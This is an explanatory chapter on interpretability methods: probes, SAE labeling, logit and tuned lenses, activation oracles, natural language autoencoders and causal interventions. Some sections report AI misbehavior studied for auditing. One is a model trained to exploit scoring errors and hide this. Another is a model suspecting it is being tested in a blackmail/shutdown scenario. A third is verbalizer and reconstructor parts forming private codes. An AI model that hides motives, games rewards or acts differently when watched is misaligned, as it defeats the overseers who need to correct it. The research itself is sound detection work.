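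The categories "mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With "black" and "white", the network would need one rule for each colour.

To find out whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they looked at the network's top eight predictions. Each illegal move among them counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move that was missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

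Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simple addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the change. Changing the owner of a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network's predictions depend on the directions the probe found.

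The board does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use simpler cues when few empty squares are left. But the network still uses the board, since changing the board late in the game left an average of only 0.11 errors.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99%, and represented it in very similar ways.

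### From a unit to a label

A researcher who starts with a unit has no correct answers to train on. She has to infer a label from the inputs that activate the unit. Large dictionaries have far too many entries for people to do this by hand, so researchers use language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical procedure for an SAE entry:

1. Run the network on a large collection of articles and record where the entry is active.
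2. Select up to ten of its strongest activations. Then divide all its activations into four equal groups by strength and select five from each. Every example consists of the token where the entry is active and up to 32 tokens before it.
3. Give these examples to a language model and ask for a one-sentence description.
4. Give the description to another language model, along with examples from different articles, and ask it to predict where the entry is active.

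Researchers score a label by how good these predictions are. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the main methods. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the model reads the label and predicts the strength of the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â:

r = Σ (a − mean of a)(â − mean of â) / √(Σ (a − mean of a)² × Σ (â − mean of â)²)

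Suppose an entry is labeled "rivers", and its activations on the four words "the Thames flooded fields" are 0, 6, 0 and 2. A model given only the label predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2, so the top of the fraction is (−2)(−2) + 4 × 6 + (−2)(−2) + 0 × (−2) = 32. The bottom is √(24 × 48) = 33.9, and the score is 0.94. The prediction missed the weak response to "fields" but got the overall pattern right.

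Another method, detection, only asks whether the entry is active somewhere in a passage. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system that uses detection and openly available models costs about 150 times less than OpenAI's. A third method, called fuzzing, marks some of the tokens and asks whether they fit the label. Both detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy:

score = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

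Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The score depends on which examples the researcher chooses. Suppose an entry responds to late payments of every kind, including rent and school fees. The table compares three labels for it on ten passages where the entry is active and ten where it isn't. The inactive passages are either random or about other financial matters.

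| Label | Active, accepted | Random inactive, rejected | Score | Financial inactive, rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late payments" | 9 | 10 | 0.95 | 9 | 0.90 |
| "money" | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.55 |
| "late card payments" | 4 | 10 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.70 |

When the inactive examples are random passages, the label "money" scores as well as the right label, because few random passages are about money. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore includes a harder test, in which the inactive examples activate a different entry with a similar direction.

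The label "late card payments" is too narrow. If late card payments produce the strongest activations, a test that uses only those activations would give the label a perfect score. Including weaker activations reveals the mistake. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that existing automatic labels often generalise too far or describe things that are not in the examples.

Disagreement between labels can also be a warning. *DECODE* (2026) collects labels from three language models for each of 16,384 SAE entries in Gemma-2-9b. It measures how closely the labels agree and how well each one predicts the entry's activity.

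### How much a high score shows

Even a high score may have little to do with the label. Chen studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and their labels. In tests of 500 SAE entries from GPT-2, the software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active examples and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and never used the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

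Chen's rule was helped by receiving the number of marks that each test used for inactive examples. A similar rule without this number scored 0.902 on another 500 entries, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks gave no clue to the answer, the rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. So the rule's earlier success does not mean that the language models were counting marks. Chen did not find that published rankings of dictionaries were wrong, but a score is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can do better on the same examples.

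A more direct check is to swap labels between entries and repeat the test. On text that Chen had selected to avoid such clues, a commercial model called Jev simulated the activations of 49 entries. Its simulations had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore carry real information, but a correlation of 0.33 means that the predictions account for only about a ninth of the variation in an entry's activity.

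The wording of a label can hint at how reliable the entry is. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE entries that reappeared in nearly every training run (stable) with those that almost never did (unstable). The word "substring" occurred in 11.3% of the labels for stable entries and 38.9% of those for unstable ones. Labels for stable entries more often described phrases, grammatical roles or meanings, and they had higher detection scores. GPT-5 classified entries as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. However, researchers have obtained plausible labels for SAEs trained on networks with random weights, so a sensible label does not prove that the original network learned anything.

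### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A label can predict new examples well and still be wrong about other kinds of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, they got a different answer from each collection of text:

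- Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date.
- Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

A researcher who used only Quora might label the neuron "questions about song meanings" and confirm the label on other Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections.

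Their explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and sentences from different collections lie in different regions of the space. Suppose the neuron's activation is the first of two coordinates. Questions about songs might lie near (5, 9) and sentences with dates near (5, −9). Both groups activate the neuron equally strongly, although they are far apart and have nothing else in common. The sentences within each group resemble each other because they are close together, so the researcher finds a clear theme whichever collection she uses.

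The same would happen with any direction, not just a neuron's. Two people independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen using a neuron, 82% of those chosen using a random direction, and 14% of those chosen at random. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections of text.

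### Concepts that people have no word for

Some units may have a consistent meaning that no existing label expresses. Chess is a good place to look for them, because chess programs are much stronger than people and experts have had centuries to name the ideas they use. AlphaZero, one of the strongest programs, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar to human chess players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong matches between the network's activations and human chess concepts. In another strong chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. As the Othello case shows, such a drop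 may mean that the deeper layers represent other concepts, or that they encode the human concepts in a form the probes don't detect.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without starting from human ones. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and recorded the activations z⁺ and z⁻ at each step t. They then looked for a direction v such that

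v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step

while keeping the total size of the weights in v small, so that most of them would be zero. If z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 4), for example, the direction (1, 0) qualifies because 3 is greater than 1, but (0, 1) does not.

This gives a direction without a name, so the researchers tested whether another player could learn it, since they had no label to check against its activity. They collected positions in which v separates the better continuation from the worse one, and used some of them to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that had agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They kept a concept if this training helped the student on new positions of the same kind more than training on other positions from AlphaZero's games did. Requiring that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.

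They also wanted concepts that were new to people. They tried to reconstruct each v from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The test compares only games, so a grandmaster might still understand an idea that rarely appears in play.

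One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit much good chess, and they acknowledge that it may miss what makes the concept distinctive.

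They therefore taught the concepts to people by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

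With only four players and a few puzzles per concept, differences in puzzle difficulty could explain some of the improvement. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves, but their experiment cannot distinguish this effect from learning a particular concept.

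## Translating a whole internal state into sentences

A label describes one neuron or direction, but an activation usually carries many features at once. To learn from labels what a language model represents at one point in a text, a researcher would have to label every active feature and then work out how they fit together. Other methods turn the whole activation into words in one step. Their output ranges from a ranking of single tokens, for the simplest method, to several paragraphs for the most elaborate.

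### Treating a middle layer as the last one

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. If h is that activation and U holds the unembeddings of all tokens, it computes

probabilities = softmax(U h)

The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Liu used this method to find that "dog" ranked above "cat" in the middle layers of a model whose final answer was "cat".

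All layers add to the same residual stream, so activations in later layers tend to resemble the final one. Activations in early layers may contain little about the next token because most of the computation has not happened yet. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also describes representational drift, in which the same feature can have different directions in different layers, but training fits the unembedding only to the directions in the last layer.

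Suppose "Paris" has the unembedding (1, 0) and "Rome" has (0, 1). A final activation of (3, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 1. If an early layer encodes the same preference as (1, 3), the logit lens wrongly puts "Rome" first. The tuned lens corrects this with a small translator for each layer:

probabilities = softmax(U(A h + b))

In the example, a matrix A that swaps the two coordinates is enough. Researchers train A and b, leaving the language model unchanged, so that the probabilities come close to the model's final ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also reports that the features that most influence the lens's output influence the model's output too.

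Because the translator is trained to match the final output, it can learn to copy changes that later layers make. If those layers reliably turn "dog" into "cat", the translator can do the same, which would hide the reversal that Liu found. Both lenses also show only candidates for the next token, so they may miss that a model represents the user as a doctor when "doctor" is not a likely next word.

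### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers can also put an activation into a second prompt, in place of one of its tokens, and let a language model continue the text. The prompt might be "The name of the city is", with the activation supplying the city. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that do this without training, Patchscopes and SelfIE.

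Training usually gives better answers. The LatentQA dataset pairs activations with questions whose answers the researchers know, because they chose the instructions the model was following. In one example, they told the model to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, so the correct answer to a question about how it engages the user mentions those paradoxes.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with small changes to its weights. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its training tasks are answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions, and predicting the tokens before or after an activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could report facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired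 through fine-tuning, even when the input text did not mention them. The oracles' training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained its own oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten points in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one gave an explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer, so a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may be only a plausible guess.

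An oracle's "no" is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle helps only if the researcher knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that needed no question, but nobody knows the correct description of an activation. They therefore scored each description by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of strengths. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model, which is the model under study:

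- The **activation verbalizer** receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
- The **activation reconstructor** is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It receives only z, and a learned linear formula turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.

All activations are first scaled to length 1. Training lowers the average squared error of the round trip:

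L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

When both parts started as plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as a token. The researchers therefore trained both parts on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

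After the warm start, training needs no more model answers. The reconstructor continues to learn by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of separate word choices and the gradient of the error cannot pass back through them. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets the reward −‖h − ĥ‖².

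Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, for a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It produces (1, 0) from another, for an error of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. A KL divergence penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it was after the warm start, so it continues to write English.

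The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require z to mean what it appears to mean. Training could produce a code that carries information between the two parts without relying on the text's ordinary meaning. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To test the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

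### From Russian answers to faulty training data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and received a reply in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

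The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples had originally been in a foreign language, and that somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A model trained on such data would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

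The faulty data are good evidence because they exist whether or not the verbalizer is right. The case also shows why it helps to get descriptions without asking a question, since a researcher using an oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit.

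The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

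The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting change to the activation produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The edit named no number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something that affects the model's choice. However, the model's behaviour in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt.

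### Unspoken suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic uses NLAs when it examines models before release, partly to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

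Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users. The signs became rarer when researchers made test prompts more realistic. They also became more common when researchers shifted the model's activations towards a direction for being tested, and rarer when they shifted them away from it.

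*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks without being a belief about being tested. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, because they marked a conversation as suspicious if any of 50 randomly chosen descriptions showed signs of suspicion.

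Planting a motive in a model allows a firmer test of an NLA. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in how its answers were scored and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because the scoring supposedly favoured it. An AI auditor with an NLA, but without the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Success depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer included individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

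### How much of the text is false

A description can be right about the subject of a text and wrong about its details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were correct more often than claims about details, and that correct claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

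*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model tried to answer questions about each text using only its description. Another split the descriptions into single claims and checked each one against the text.

| Target model | Properties of the text identified | Right continuation chosen out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
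|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column includes claims that the text neither states nor rules out, so the share of false claims is lower than that column shows. The descriptions were informative as a whole, although most of their individual claims had no support.

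Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the FVE rose. One reason may be that some useful information does not raise the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly rules out the last two. The remaining two still average to (0, 0), so the best guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the description.

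Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.6), knowing that the activation is horizontal makes (1, 0) the likely answer. For Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

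In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for correct claims, which a language model judged by comparing the descriptions with the text and with likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For instance, it wrote "indie style" where it had previously listed genres and artists. Using the reward only for a short period at the end of training made the claims much more accurate without making them vague.

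They also found that after the first 100 rounds of training, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book had been written.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so if an activation contains the word "Japan" and the verbalizer answers "yen", the currency may have come from the verbalizer. Li and colleagues tested this on questions about currencies, athletes and similar facts. A trained verbalizer that received only activations from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average, the same score as the ordinary model, which received only the text. Correct answers to such questions therefore cannot show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input.

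The researchers then taught target models facts about invented people. When a person's country could be guessed from their name, a trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and to 0% when they also made up the countries. They had checked that the target model had learned the made-up facts. In the opposite experiment, the verbalizer had learned the facts and the target model had not. A faithful translation of the target model's internal state could have included the right answer only by luck, but the verbalizer gave it 12% to 45% of the time.

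Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and other results show that verbalizers can sometimes report information they do not already contain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model and gave the difference to an NLA made for the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. That NLA contained no information about the secrets, so the information must have come from the activations. However, a secret word is an ordinary word, which is easier to express than a made-up fact.

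Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also contain information a model fails to report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of a student writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The verbalizer may have inferred some of this information itself, so the result doesn't show that the model inferred it while reading.

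### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Even if all the information comes from the activation, a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the score would be the same if the second claim were removed, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

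Some evidence suggests that a description's truth affects its score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones increased the error more than deleting false ones. But they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing. Deleting false claims on a related subject also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern is expected if the score rewards closeness to the activation and true claims are usually closer.

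*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The method replaces one claim with a false alternative, such as 1519 with 1619, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is probably an underestimate, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Still, the reconstruction depended more on the general subject than on the details.

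Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words helped the reconstruction. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these words. Paraphrasing the released NLA's text lowered its scores only slightly, so there is no sign that it relies on such codes.

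### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model. The method, RECAP, adds linear probes during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts easy for them to read:

total loss = language-model loss + w × probe loss

The weight w sets how much the probes count. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP. New probes did better than the verbalizer, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

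RECAP helps only with facts that engineers choose in advance, so it would give little help to an auditor looking for a motive that nobody anticipated. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps if later training leaves out the probes. RECAP ensures that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it. In Pythia, changing the stored information barely affected the model's behaviour.

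### Describing another model's features

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog, noticed that a verbalizer sometimes describes a single SAE direction sensibly, although it was trained on whole activations. They do not know why this works. *SAEVerbalizer* trains a verbalizer specifically for SAE directions. Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so it would also be useful if one could serve several models, and *SAEVerbalizer* uses an adapter for features from other models.

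In a small test, a researcher tried something similar with two existing NLAs. The researcher used 1,000 sentences to fit a linear map from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to those of Gemma-3-27B, then applied it to 45 of Qwen's SAE directions. Gemma's verbalizer described the results, and the researcher compared its descriptions with those from Qwen's own verbalizer, using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. On average, the similarity was 0.16 higher for descriptions of the same feature than for descriptions of different features. Mixing in an average Gemma activation raised the gap to 0.21.

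The translation therefore kept the broad meaning but changed some details. For example, a feature for food and recipes became one for preparing mushrooms. The test compared two verbalizers with each other, not with the inputs that activate the features, so it does not show that either was right. Li and colleagues had much less success between Llama and Ministral, where a trained verbalizer answered at most 20% of the questions correctly in any category.

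### Rules for reading a description

- **Look for themes that recur.** Generate descriptions for several neighbouring tokens and give little weight to a name, date or quotation that appears only once.
- **Check what can be checked.** Compare claims about the input with the input itself. The error rate is a warning about claims that cannot be checked, which may be wrong even more often.
- **Separate content from purpose.** "The text contains an apology" and "the model wants to soften bad news" need different evidence, and the FVE supports neither of them individually.
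- **Try the text alone.** Give the same text to a language model without the activations. If it reaches the same conclusion, the description has added little.
- **Edit the claim.** Change the part that matters and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the result hardly moves, the reconstruction does not support the claim. If it does move, add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.
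- **Do not treat silence as an all-clear.** The information may be in another layer or at another token. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so researchers usually examine only a small part of a long conversation.

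## Testing an interpretation by changing the numbers

A researcher can test an interpretation by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. The edits to the Othello network's board were one such test. A probe cannot replace this kind of test because it can detect information that the network never uses, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows with a simple network. Researchers can change an activation in several ways, and these support different conclusions.

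### Removing, adding and swapping

Geiger and colleagues explain their method with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Suppose a researcher believes that the network first stores the sum of x and y in an activation a and z in an activation b, then adds a and b. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, a and b would both be 3, and the output would be 6.

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 6 to 3, so the network depends on a. But a would also be zero if x and y were both 0, so the ablation gives the rest of the network false information rather than none. Using the average has the same problem. The average of a over all inputs is 9, which would raise the output to 12. In a large network, the output may get worse after an ablation only because later layers received a value they never normally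 get.

Steering adds something to an activation, often a multiple of a direction. If the researcher adds 2 to a, the output rises to 8, as her interpretation predicts. But it also rises to 8 if she adds 2 to b. Steering shows how an activation affects the output, but not which inputs the activation depends on. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained language models have directions that change a verb from singular to plural even though they do not distinguish singular subjects from plural ones.

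Steering can also have side effects. When researchers changed Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model wrote some odd lines of verse. These effects are hard to interpret because the direction may be wrong, or it may be right but also affect other things.

An interchange intervention replaces an activation on one input, called the base, with the value it has on another, called the source. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 3, 8. In the source run, a is 7. The researcher copies this 7 into the base run and lets the network finish. If she is right about a, the output will be 10. The table shows what would happen if a carried something else.

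| What a carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y only | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

One swap is not always enough to test the interpretation. With the source 5, 2, 8, for example, the output would be 10 whether a carried x + y or only x. The researcher therefore repeats the test with many pairs of base and source. This network has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs. If the output matches the interpretation's prediction for all of them, a plays the role of x + y in the network's calculation, even if z could also be decoded from it with a probe.

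### Matching a network to an algorithm

The researcher needs a complete algorithm, such as "add x and y, then add z", and not just a label for an activation, to predict the output of each swap. If Lucie's bank thought that an activation in SmartCredit represented late payments, it would also have to say how the network combines late payments with the rest of her file to predict the output of a swap.

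The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network and compares the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they agree:

accuracy = swaps with the same output / swaps tested

If 930 of 1,000 swaps agree, the accuracy is 0.93. With only two possible outputs, random guessing gives about 0.5. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, uses this accuracy as a measure of how closely an algorithm matches a network.

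An algorithm that matches a network perfectly is called a causal abstraction of the network. This means that researchers can pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The algorithm leaves out most of what the network computes, but it correctly predicts the effect of any change to its own variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually require each variable to be paired with a separate part of the network.

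Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks that had learned to compare sentences. For example, a network should answer that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can solve such problems by comparing matching words, then the phrases they form, and finally the whole sentences. A network based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test problems right, and a simpler one got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's structure, but gave no sign that the simpler one did.

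### Searching for the direction that carries a variable

In the adding network, one activation held the whole sum. A trained network is more likely to spread it over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold x + y along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6). For the inputs 1, 2, 3 their activations are

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 4.2)

and for 4, 3, 8 they are (−2.2, 10.4). Swapping only the first neuron changes the output from 6 to 6.32, and swapping only the second changes it to 14.68. Neither result is 10, although the network does compute x + y.

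The researcher has to swap the value along a direction d and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) d

Along d = (0.6, 0.8), the base has the value 3 and the source has 7. The new activation is (−0.6, 4.2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 7.4). It still has the value 3 along the direction for z, so the output is 10.

In practice, nobody knows d in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding it. The researcher chooses an algorithm and collects pairs of inputs. She keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust d until swaps along it give the outputs the algorithm predicts. If a variable is encoded in a subspace of more than one dimension, she searches for several directions at right angles to each other. *Arithmetic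 in the Wild* (2026), which examines how Llama adds, describes the same method.
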